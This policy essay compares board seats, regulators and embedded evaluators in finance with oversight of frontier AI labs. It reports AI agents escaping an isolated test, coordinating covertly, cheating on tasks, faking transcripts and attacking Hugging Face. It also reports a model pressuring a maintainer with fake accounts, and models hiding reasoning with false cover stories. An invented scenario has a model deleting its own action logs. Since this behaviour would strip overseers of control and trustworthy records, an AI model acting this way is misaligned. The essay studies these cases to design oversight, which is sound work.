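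The President's five directors had no special source of information. Rudman's team, which the board had hired, found that managers gave the directors incomplete and sometimes misleading information about accounting. OFHEO put more blame on the board, criticising it for failing to inform itself and for deferring to the chief executive, and required stronger procedures for overseeing management in its settlement plans. Both accounts could be true, since managers can more easily mislead a board that asks few questions.

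OFHEO's success came late. Its examiners had been reviewing Fannie Mae throughout the years of manipulation, but they looked much harder only after an accounting scandal at its main competitor, Freddie Mac. They also got information from Roger Barnes, a Fannie Mae manager who had raised concerns inside the company without success. As at Union Pacific, someone on the staff knew about the problem first, but Barnes, unlike the staff there, could take his evidence to a regulator with the power to demand the company's records.

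OFHEO reported that Fannie Mae's lobbyists had fought back by trying to get Congress to prompt an investigation of OFHEO. That pressure would have reached the agency's leaders even if every examiner had been incorruptible. The lobbying didn't stop the special examination, perhaps because the Freddie Mac scandal had made it politically risky to side with Fannie Mae.

President George W. Bush stopped filling the five seats in 2004, and Congress abolished them in 2008. Later that year, the government took control of Fannie Mae after heavy mortgage losses. OFHEO had exposed the company's false accounts, but neither the reformed board nor the regulator kept the company from taking risks it couldn't afford.

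### India's banks

The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, supervises commercial banks and also has a nominee on the boards of those the government owns. For more than 25 years, experts and its own leaders have argued that it shouldn't do both.

In 1998, a government committee on financial reform recommended that the Reserve Bank withdraw its nominees from bank boards because they conflicted with its role as regulator. The Reserve Bank soon removed them from the stronger private banks. A spokesperson told Business Standard that those banks were financially strong and had better managers. The Reserve Bank also wanted their boards to decide independently, and to avoid the impression that the banks favoured depositors in their decisions. Its choice of banks suggests that it regarded a nominee as extra support for a weak bank.

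The state-owned banks kept their nominees. Raghuram Rajan, the Reserve Bank's governor, wrote to the government in August 2016 proposing that the Reserve Bank "perform a purely regulatory role" and leave the boards, according to Business Standard. BloombergQuint's *No RBI Nominee Should Be On Boards Of State-Owned Banks* (2018) reports that his successor, Urjit Patel, made the same request to a parliamentary committee in June 2018, citing a conflict of interest.

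A board seat can co-opt the regulator that fills it. If the Reserve Bank's nominee helps approve a large loan that later goes bad, the Reserve Bank's inspectors can't criticise the decision without also criticising the nominee.

Patel was speaking at a hearing on a fraud at Punjab National Bank, one of the largest state-owned banks. Since 2011, a few employees at a branch in Mumbai had issued guarantees that let companies linked to the jeweller Nirav Modi borrow from other banks without the required collateral. They sent the guarantees through the international payments network SWIFT but didn't record them in the bank's main computer system. The bank disclosed the fraud in February 2018 and eventually put the loss at about $2 billion.

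Neither the Reserve Bank of India's inspectors nor its nominee on the board of Punjab National Bank discovered the fraud. It was exposed in January 2018, after the employee who had run it retired and his replacement asked Nirav Modi's companies for collateral. The guarantees were missing from the records used to prepare the board's papers, so a director had almost no chance of noticing them. Inspectors had a better chance, because they could have compared the bank's SWIFT messages with its main system. The Reserve Bank had warned banks about this weakness since 2016 but had relied on them to fix it. For an AI lab, the equivalent check would be to compare the computing power its machines have used with the training runs it has reported.

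Patel and the government drew opposite lessons from the fraud. Patel argued that the Reserve Bank's powers over state-owned banks were too weak, since it couldn't remove their directors as it could at private banks. The government rejected his request to withdraw the Reserve Bank's nominees from their boards. Jha reports in *Govt decides against removing RBI nominees from PSB boards, cites NPA issue* that an official said the nominees should stay while banks were struggling with bad loans and fraud. But the nominee on Punjab National Bank's board hadn't prevented the fraud, so the government needed other evidence that nominees helped.

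A committee led by the banker P. J. Nayak had given a better reason for keeping the nominees in place. According to Business Standard, it opposed withdrawing them in 2014 unless the banks' boards first gained more power. A large state-owned bank can have 16 directors, but the newspaper reported in 2026 that most such banks have only two or three independent directors besides executives and official nominees. Removing the Reserve Bank's nominee from such a board could leave even fewer people willing to question a bad decision.

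Reserve Bank nominees still sit on bank boards. Rules that the Reserve Bank of India (2025) issued in November 2025 keep them, and the government's nominee, off the committee that handles nominations and pay. The rules also require a bank to keep a detailed record of each director's dissents. This gives a nominee some protection against co-optation, because she can later show that she opposed a decision. But the board must also review the findings of the Reserve Bank's annual inspection, so she still helps the bank respond to criticism from her own institution.

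Yes Bank, a private Indian lender, is another case in which inspectors found the problem before a public director arrived. Reserve Bank of India inspectors concluded that in March 2016 the bank had more than six times as many bad loans as it had reported. In 2019, the Reserve Bank put one of its former deputy governors on the board, but the losses were probably already too large for any director to prevent. Ten months later, the Reserve Bank had to take control of the bank.

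### American banks that missed their dividends

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Treasury invested in 707 banks through its Capital Purchase Program. The banks were supposed to pay it a dividend every quarter. If a bank missed six payments, the Treasury could nominate up to two directors, and before that it could send an observer to board meetings. Bank regulators continued to examine the same banks.

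The U.S. Treasury's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that these directors weren't government employees and didn't represent the Treasury. The bank paid them, they owed shareholders the same duties as any other director, and they couldn't make the bank pay its dividends. Once they joined the board, the Treasury withdrew its observer, an employee who reported to it but had no vote. That left it with one or two directors who could vote but didn't work for it. A government that wanted both information and influence at a lab would do better to keep its observer after appointing directors.

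The directors didn't get the government's money back quickly. Banking Exchange's *TARP participants with Treasury-appointed directors on their boards* lists Anchor BanCorp Wisconsin and First Banks with two such directors each. Anchor had missed 16 payments, four years' worth, on a $110 million investment, and First Banks had missed 15. Skipping payments to save cash may have been right for these banks, and a director with a duty to the bank would have had good reason to support it.

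The Treasury rarely used its right to appoint directors. Tor and Stovall counted only 15 cases in *Treasury as boardroom recruiter*, although more than 100 banks had missed six payments. They found that banks with Treasury directors had done better than banks in general. But the Treasury gave priority to investments above $25 million and chose banks partly by whether it thought a new director could help, so some of these banks might have recovered without one.

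Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues (2021) provide stronger evidence in *The Carrot and the Stick*. They found that the number of banks missing payments dropped sharply after the fifth missed payment, just before the Treasury gained the right to appoint directors. If banks had missed payments only because they had run out of money, so many would have had no obvious reason to stop at five. Managers apparently disliked the prospect of a Treasury director enough to find the cash. Mücke and colleagues also found that banks performed better after the Treasury appointed directors.

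The government could influence boards without a formal right to a seat. Fisher, in *When the Government Attempts to Change the Board, Investors Should Know*, writes that in 2008 and 2009 the government "effectively hired and fired directors" at the insurer American International Group and at Bank of America, both of which depended on its financial help. Fisher objects to the secrecy, because any investor who did the same would have had to make a public filing. Governments will probably have similar informal influence over labs that depend on them for contracts, export licences or electricity, and the public would find this influence harder to monitor than the vote of a known director.

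### The best case for a government director

A government director can learn about a decision before managers commit to it. By the time Lutnick intervened at Granite City, US Steel had told its workers about its plan, and the reversal embarrassed the company. If a director had warned managers during planning that the government would object, they might have dropped the plan without a public fight. Such influence leaves few records, so the historical record probably makes directors look less effective than they were.

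Government directors have also exposed a company's conduct at least once, at the Second Bank of the United States. The bank was a private company that held the federal government's money, and the President appointed five of its 25 directors. In 1833, government directors told President Andrew Jackson that the bank had spent tens of thousands of dollars on printing to defend itself politically. Jackson used their report to help justify moving the government's money to other banks. He had already been trying to destroy the bank, so the report may not have changed his mind.

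The bank had tried to keep these directors uninformed. Jackson complained that none of them sat on any committee that year, and that a small committee made the largest loans without reporting to the full board. Adams and Ferreira's theory predicts that managers will withhold information from a director they expect to cause trouble. The Senate, where Jackson's opponents had a majority, then refused to confirm several of the directors for another term because they had passed on what they knew.

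A lab could use the same tactic. A law creating government directors could give them a seat on any committee that handles safety, as Congress did at Union Pacific, and protect them from removal for what they report. Union Pacific's government directors had committee seats and still failed, so the law would also need to deal with money and conflicts of interest.

Who fills a government board seat may matter as much as the powers that come with it. Kraakman and Gilson, two law professors, worried that if the Treasury picked directors for the companies it had rescued, it would favour people who put the government's interests first. They proposed an independent nonprofit to find and screen candidates. At a lab, that could make it harder for a president to use the seat to speed up development or reward a political ally. It could also produce a director who, like the Treasury's at the rescued banks,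 has no duty to tell the government anything.

Congress could adapt the rule on missed dividends for AI labs, letting the government appoint directors only if a lab repeatedly failed to fix problems that inspectors had found. If the lab's managers disliked the prospect as much as the bankers did, the threat would give inspectors more leverage. But it would work only if the government carried it out, and the Treasury appointed directors at fewer than one in six of the banks where it could have.

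## What boards and outside evaluators have learned inside AI labs

As far as the public knows, no frontier lab has had a government director or a resident inspector. The closest equivalents are the labs' own directors and the outside evaluators the labs have chosen to let in.

### OpenAI's directors in 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the company, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors said only that he hadn't been "consistently candid" with them. Altman returned five days later, after employees protested, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

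One of the three, Helen Toner, gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In 2025, Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before its release without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI, and that nobody had told OpenAI's directors. They found out because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

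Much of the directors' other evidence also came from inside the company. Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, sent the independent directors a long memo that relied heavily on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In Elon Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing, and Murati that Altman "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Piedmont Exedra reported that testimony from another director who had voted to fire Altman suggested OpenAI wasn't properly fulfilling its mission.

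These witnesses were parties to a bitter dispute. A law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that it came from a breakdown in trust and not from concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. Even so, a board with the power to dismiss Altman depended on employees to learn things he hadn't told it. Its leverage was also weaker than it looked, since the employees' protest reversed the firing, the strongest decision a board can make, in less than a week. A single government director would probably have less information and less leverage than that board did.

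### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024, can halt a release, according to OpenAI (2025). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. On many other occasions it had asked for more data before its final review, which also held a model back. He said nobody had resisted, according to Not For Private Gain. This is the best available evidence that a board-level body can change a lab's safety decisions. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models were delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee prevented a serious risk or only waited for paperwork.

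The committee's known interventions all concerned releases, but OpenAI's most serious known incident happened before release, during training and testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The table combines the accounts of Not For Private Gain and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI.

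| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, start using an improvised message board to communicate |
| 27 June | OpenAI staff link suspicious activity to a hacking test but advise that there is no need to stop it |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, and OpenAI wipes the message board when it rebuilds the server |
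| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents begin the attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models did it |

A team at OpenAI had noticed the agents' messages as early as May but hadn't understood what they meant. As at Davis-Besse, people saw separate signs of a problem but nobody connected them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around broken tools in ways the company hadn't intended. OpenAI had monitors that could read the reasoning a model writes before acting, but it hadn't run them on these tests. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the safeguards in its public products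 would have recognised the attack as unsafe.

It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members all work part-time, has any staff of its own to oversee the company. The agreement with the California Attorney General offers a remedy. It requires the company to provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision on what is reasonable. However, at the time of the attack, every member of that board except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

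### Paul Christiano's roles at OpenAI and in government

In September 2026, OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, gave a board seat to Paul Christiano, who also works for the US government. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He later evaluated frontier models for the government.

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, however, he is a director of the Foundation and a member of its Safety and Security Committee, but only a board observer at the company. He is also a senior technical adviser at the Commerce Department's CAISI, where he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other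 companies' models.

The appointment helped OpenAI meet a condition of its 2025 restructuring. Delaware required at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, not to serve on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Christiano became the second such director about seven weeks before the deadline.

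Christiano works for the government but doesn't represent it at OpenAI. The Foundation chose him, and the recusals keep his two jobs separate. They are a big loss for CAISI, because he is known there for evaluating models and can no longer help it test those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Extending the recusal to OpenAI's competitors is sensible, because a harsh verdict on one of them could help OpenAI, but CAISI has few people with his experience.

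OpenAI gives up less, since the announcement places no limit on what Christiano can do for the committee. But the company can't use him to argue its case inside CAISI, and he won't learn from new government tests how OpenAI's safeguards compare with those of other labs. The public also loses something, because he can't act as a CAISI adviser on an alarming result he sees at OpenAI. India's central bank made the opposite choice. It kept its nominees on the boards of banks it inspects, and the conflict of interest has remained.

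Christiano seems unlikely to reassure the public on OpenAI's behalf. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he did not mean his joining as an endorsement. He also said that he owns no OpenAI shares, and confirmed that he signed the company's standard exit agreement, which restricted criticism of it, when he left in 2021.

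Some readers still thought the appointment would co-opt him. One former OpenAI researcher argued that ties to the company had led safety researchers, including both of them, to behave with less integrity. Another reader replied that it could be useful for some thoughtful people to give up their public voice for influence inside a powerful institution. Readers also disagreed about whether he had already given up his public voice. One pointed out that he had softened his statement because he was now a director, and another found it starker than his earlier writing. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say whether he has changed a decision there.

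### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic brings outsiders into its governance differently, through its Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Fortune's account of the company's October 2026 filing to go public, the trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, and the trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost all other shareholder decisions, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1% of the vote. The trust's power has no end date, but the terms allow amendments.

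The trustees have no obvious financial reason to favour a risky release, so they are less exposed to material capture than most directors. Much less is known about what they learn from Anthropic's risk reports, and no trustee has given public testimony like Kolter's about holding back a model. Anthropic has said it delayed an early stage of training for one recent model to improve security. It is unclear whether the trust or the board contributed to that decision, so the trust's influence on safety remains largely unproven.

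### METR's first look inside four labs

Outside evaluators have published much more about what they saw. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's unedited reasoning. The companies also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. Separately, an Anthropic employee arranged for an evaluator to work inside the company and try to defeat its monitoring of agents.

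METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the conditions for a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It found that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it very resistant to the companies' countermeasures. METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

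That warning proved accurate. METR published it on 19 May, a week after OpenAI's agents began using their first message board. The assessment covered a period that ended in March, so METR could describe the general danger but not the particular case developing at OpenAI. An evaluator who had stayed would have had a chance to notice the messages, although OpenAI's own staff saw them and missed their significance.

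The companies couldn't veto METR's public report, which METR called an improvement on earlier arrangements that had required company approval. But each company could remove its own unpublished information from it, and any of them could quit without METR announcing it, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. METR also admitted that it had left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend fully and not very relevant, and had avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

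METR said it made these choices because it needs good working relationships with the labs. Supervisors at the New York Fed gave a similar reason for deferring to banks, even though they had a legal right to the information. METR has no such right, and companies give it free access to their models and free tokens (credits to run them) for its evaluations and research.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, starting on the evening of 29 July. OpenAI asked them back twice, which brought the total to six days.

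The investigators were skilled and OpenAI was cooperative, but they still needed several visits to learn what to ask for and how to read it. At first, they had about 285 transcripts, the records of what each agent did and how it reasoned, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit, OpenAI added nearly 1,200 from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators had also assumed that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, referred to a stage of the agents' project. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the activity.

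The investigators worked out much of what had happened. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents a test of hacking skills that included some impossible tasks. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. But they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents also learned to fake parts of their own transcripts. The investigators found fakes in more than 7% of the transcripts, all small and easy to spot.

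The day before the investigation began, METR published a list of what an outsider needs after an incident like this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the list. The table compares it with what OpenAI provided, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| Access METR thought necessary | Access at OpenAI |
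|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | The main model was unavailable; OpenAI said it had locked its own researchers out too |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board in the main week |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |

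OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which didn't include how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, how well the company's safeguards worked or whether its plans to fix them were adequate. OpenAI could remove any unpublished information from the report except the scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed thirty quotations of the agents' reasoning, whereas the investigators' private report contained more than a hundred. METR said that the public report noted any removals important to its conclusions.

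The investigators were also short of time and had too much text to read themselves, so they used about $400,000 of free credits to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it. The same model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. They found that it made mistakes and sometimes sided with the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A resident inspector would have the same problem at this scale, unless her agency had its own model that it trusted.

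In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one critic argued that no other industry would call such an investigation independent, because METR's future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. METR acknowledged part of this, saying its staff knew that a harsh report could discourage labs from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced how they handled edits and redactions. But they stood by their findings, many of which were embarrassing for OpenAI. The stronger objection is that OpenAI called in the investigators eight days after it had admitted responsibility, when refusing outside scrutiny would have looked bad, so the case doesn't show that a lab would give the same access to someone investigating a problem the public hadn't heard about.

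### Government testers

The American and British governments have tested models under voluntary arrangements too. OpenAI described two examples in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). CAISI, the American body, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a model that operates a computer for its user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. Combined with a method of hijacking the agent, these flaws let an attacker take over that computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Britain's AI Security Institute received unreleased versions of safeguards against biological misuse, along with the private reasoning of a model that monitored for such misuse. It then sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

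In these cases, testers who could not order repairs got problems fixed quickly because the company also wanted its product to be secure. The cases are weaker evidence of what would happen if a repair meant postponing a major release.

In July 2026, the British institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking test with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It then replayed the scenario and reported that October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that telling the model its target was a real and unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

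Testers learned this only because they could run the model repeatedly under different conditions, which a director reading board papers can't do. The incident also shows that evaluators can create risks of their own. An agency that tests dangerous models needs secure facilities and someone outside the agency to check them.

Access like this still falls well short of what a thorough audit would need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they examine the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions and allocates computing power. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level.

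In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the best existing practice reached level one. They recommended level two as a near-term goal for the leading labs and considered levels three and four not yet feasible. METR's work at the four companies later that year went beyond testing single models, so it was arguably a step towards level two. But a company that could choose the questions or leave quietly could have hidden a problem. The labs that let METR in may also be more open than those that didn't, so its experience isn't a reliable guide to what evaluators would find elsewhere.

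A law could compel a lab to give an inspector more access than METR had, but Brundage and colleagues' assessment suggests that some obstacles are technical, so an inspector with every legal right might still be unable to prove that the lab had shown her everything.

### What employees told a reporter

In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions. They said that internal tests had shown the models to be difficult or even impossible to control, and that some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted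 the companies to stop training new models.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even when that goes against its own interests.

The sources were anonymous and may be wrong about the models, and "many" could mean dozens of employees or thousands. But similar worries had been public for months. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), the signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. Some senior people at the labs already shared the general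 concern. Mills's new claim was that employees were worried about particular models the companies already had.

An inspector or embedded evaluator working at the labs every day would probably have heard this first. She could have talked to the researchers as they ran the tests and looked for the false cover stories in the transcripts herself. But she would have needed the employees' trust, and some people who will talk to a reporter anonymously might not talk to a government official. An evaluator from a private organisation might have an advantage there, as Leicht expects, but only while on site. METR's visit to OpenAI in August ended three months before Mills published her report.

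OpenAI's committee might have been the next to find out. Kolter and Christiano are both AI researchers, and Christiano used to work at the company, so a worried employee might well contact one of them. The directors learned about the test in India in a similar way before GPT-4's release, from an employee's remark in a hallway, but whether a director hears things this way is a matter of luck.

A government director with an ordinary seat would probably have been the last to hear. Several of the employees told Mills that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Those executives decide what goes into the board's papers, and if the director had heard a rumour and asked about it, they would have been the ones to answer.

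## One AI deployment decision followed under each arrangement

This case and its numbers are invented. A frontier lab has trained a new model, and over eight weeks its managers decide whether to let the model run much of the lab's AI research. The safety team has a worrying test result that it can't yet explain.

Outsiders would normally know nothing about such a decision. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators can't reliably find out what internal systems exist, what they can do or how a company uses them.

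### Eight weeks at the lab

The lab's board has ten members, and a government director would be the eleventh. The board meets at the start of week 1 and the end of week 8, a normal gap for a large American company. The table shows what happens if no outsider intervenes.

| Week | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The board approves more computing power for "automated research", and the model finishes training |
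| 2 | In a simulated research job, the model deletes entries from the log of its own actions in 6 of 400 tasks; the safety team rewords the instructions, and it deletes nothing in another 400 |
| 3 | The safety team asks for three weeks to find out why; the head of research blames the original wording and starts a pilot that gives the model 5% of the lab's experiments |
| 4 | Managers draft a risk assessment that calls the deletions a "probable test error" |
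| 5 | An engineer notices two gaps in the pilot's logs and mentions them in a message channel |
| 6 | The chief executive accepts the assessment and approves the full plan |
| 7 | The model takes over 60% of the lab's experiments, and the directors receive their papers for the next meeting |
| 8 | The board meets |

All six deletions came in the first of two equally large runs. If the wording made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 64, the same as tossing six heads in a row. So the wording probably mattered, and there are two plausible reasons. The original instructions included keeping files tidy, and the model may have applied this too literally. Or the new instructions may have made the test easier to recognise, and the model may have behaved well because it detected the test. In that case, it might also tamper with the evidence about its real work, including the training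 of its successor.

The safety team wants to compare the model's logs of real experiments with records that the lab's computers keep separately. Until it does, nobody will know which explanation is right. An overseer can make a difference only if, by the end of week 6, it has learned about the dispute and is able to delay the expansion.

### One government director

In week 1, the government director hears about the plan directly from the chief executive, before the safety team has tested the finished model. She asks what evidence would make him stop, and he promises to keep the board informed. This is her best opportunity, because if she could persuade five colleagues to require board approval for the expansion, the managers would have to come back to the board before week 7.

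She doesn't persuade them, and for the next five weeks she hears nothing about the test. She asks for an update in week 4 and learns that testing is on schedule, which is true. She has a legal right to the test logs, but she doesn't know that they contain anything unusual. Anyone on the safety team could phone her, but none of them has met her.

Her papers arrive in week 7 and mention "a logging anomaly in an early test, since resolved". She asks for the raw results and gets them four days later, when the model is already running most of the experiments. In week 8, she proposes suspending the plan until the comparison is complete, but the proposal gets only four of the 11 votes and needs six.

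Even if she had won the right to a board vote in week 6, the other board members would have relied on the same "probable test error" assessment. She might still alert the department that appointed her, if the terms of her appointment allow it, but the department would have nobody in the lab to check her account.

### Six evaluators and an agency that can stop the plan

Now suppose six embedded evaluators work at the lab for a federal agency. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes evaluators with access like that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. In this example, the law guarantees that access. Two evaluators track how the lab uses computing power, two repeat safety tests, and two read internal messages and talk to staff.

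The evaluators aren't at the board meeting in week 1, but a few days later they notice that someone has reserved a lot of computing power for the new model. They see the deletions in the test logs on the day of the test. In week 3, the safety team tells them the head of research is refusing its request for more time, and the evaluators repeat the test themselves. In week 4, they read the draft assessment, find no evidence for the word "probable", and send the agency a written finding. The following week, they see the engineer's message and add the two gaps in the pilot's logs to the finding.

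In week 6, the agency orders the lab to keep the model at 5% of experiments until the safety team finishes its comparison. The expansion then starts in week 10, but only if the model's logs match the computers' records.

This requires the agency to act within two weeks on evidence that is still ambiguous. The chief executive could phone the Commerce Secretary in week 5 and warn that a delay would help a competitor. The agency's lawyers might want to give the company a month to respond. If the order arrived in week 10, the model would already have spent three weeks running most of the lab's research, even though the evaluators had correctly identified the problem early. The Federal Reserve was similarly slow to act on Silicon Valley Bank.

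The agency could also stop the plan and then find that the harmless explanation was correct. The lab would have lost three weeks of faster research, and officials might hesitate to intervene next time. A delay can be the right decision even if the danger turns out not to be real, but the agency would have to be willing to defend it.

### The same evaluators without the power to stop it

If the agency has no power to stop the plan, the evaluators still know as much by week 4, but the chief executive can go ahead after they tell him his assessment is weak. They have some leverage if they are allowed to publish their finding, or if he fears being blamed for ignoring it. CAISI's testers got OpenAI to fix security flaws within one business day, but OpenAI wanted those repairs. Here, following the evaluators' advice would delay a project that the chief executive wants to start.

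A weakness of OpenAI's proposal for federal oversight is that CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them, and a company could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Anthropic's later proposal would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

Evaluators without that power would still be useful, because the government would know what risk the lab was taking and could look for other ways to intervene. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model in 2026, officials were apparently caught by surprise and relied on powers not designed for frontier AI, according to LawAI, a think tank that studies AI and the law. The company got no due process. With evaluators inside the lab, officials would have more warning, but they might still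 have to improvise.

### Both arrangements together

If the lab has both a government director and evaluators backed by the agency's power, it might delay the plan voluntarily. The evaluators tell the agency about the deletions in week 2, and the agency tells the director, assuming Congress has allowed it to. She asks the chair to call a special meeting in week 5. The other directors learn that the safety team disagrees with the managers and that the agency may stop the plan anyway. They tell the chief executive to wait for the comparison.

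He might instead propose a compromise at that meeting: the model gets 30% of experiments, under an extra monitor. The director thinks this is reasonable and votes for it. In week 8, the comparison shows that the model has been deleting log entries in real experiments, and the evaluators recommend a complete halt. The lab's lawyers reply that the government's own director approved the arrangement. Officials at the agency now have to overrule a colleague as well as the company.

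Having both arrangements could also make each less effective. The evaluators might not press the chief executive because they expect the director to, while the director assumes the evaluators would call her if anything were seriously wrong. Managers who know that the director talks to the agency might settle the plan among themselves before the board meeting.

### Enough people who understand the models

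Khan counts roughly five frontier labs, so putting six evaluators at each would take about 30 people on site. Six is fairly generous, since Leicht, in *send them in*, imagines only "a few people" at a lab at any one time. An agency would also need specialists who could repeat difficult tests, and spare staff to cover training, leave and rotation.

The table gives estimated costs. The think tank IFP estimates that a technical employee at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, based on a salary of $195,200. The staff numbers are illustrative, and the last column doubles the cost per person.

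| Staff | People | Annual cost at IFP's rate | Annual cost at double that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators at five labs | 30 | $10.5 million | $21 million |
| Specialists at headquarters | 20 | $7 million | $14 million |
| Cover for training, leave and rotation | 10 | $3.5 million | $7 million |
| Total | 60 | $21 million | $42 million |

This is a small sum for the federal government but a large one for CAISI, which had about $15 million for 2026. The President's budget request for 2027 would raise that to $27 million. IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year for the work the administration has already assigned it, so resident teams would probably need extra money. Computers and secure buildings would cost more still. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with its own high-security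 computing facilities, at a setup cost of $155–275 million.

Recruitment is a harder problem than the budget. Federal pay scales stop at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the cap for most government workers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. An evaluator who has to challenge a lab's head of research would need more experience than a new PhD. In April 2026, NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, listed CAISI's cyber team and its chemical and biological team as not hiring.

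LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues that keeping hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would be too expensive and probably impossible under existing pay ceilings. It recommends preparing to bring in outside experts quickly during a crisis. Cost is less of an objection to resident evaluators, because five labs need only dozens of people. Congress could also lift the pay ceiling and charge the labs for the cost, as it has for national bank examiners. Temporary experts could help with the disputed test in week 3, but they wouldn't have been at the lab in week 2 to notice it.

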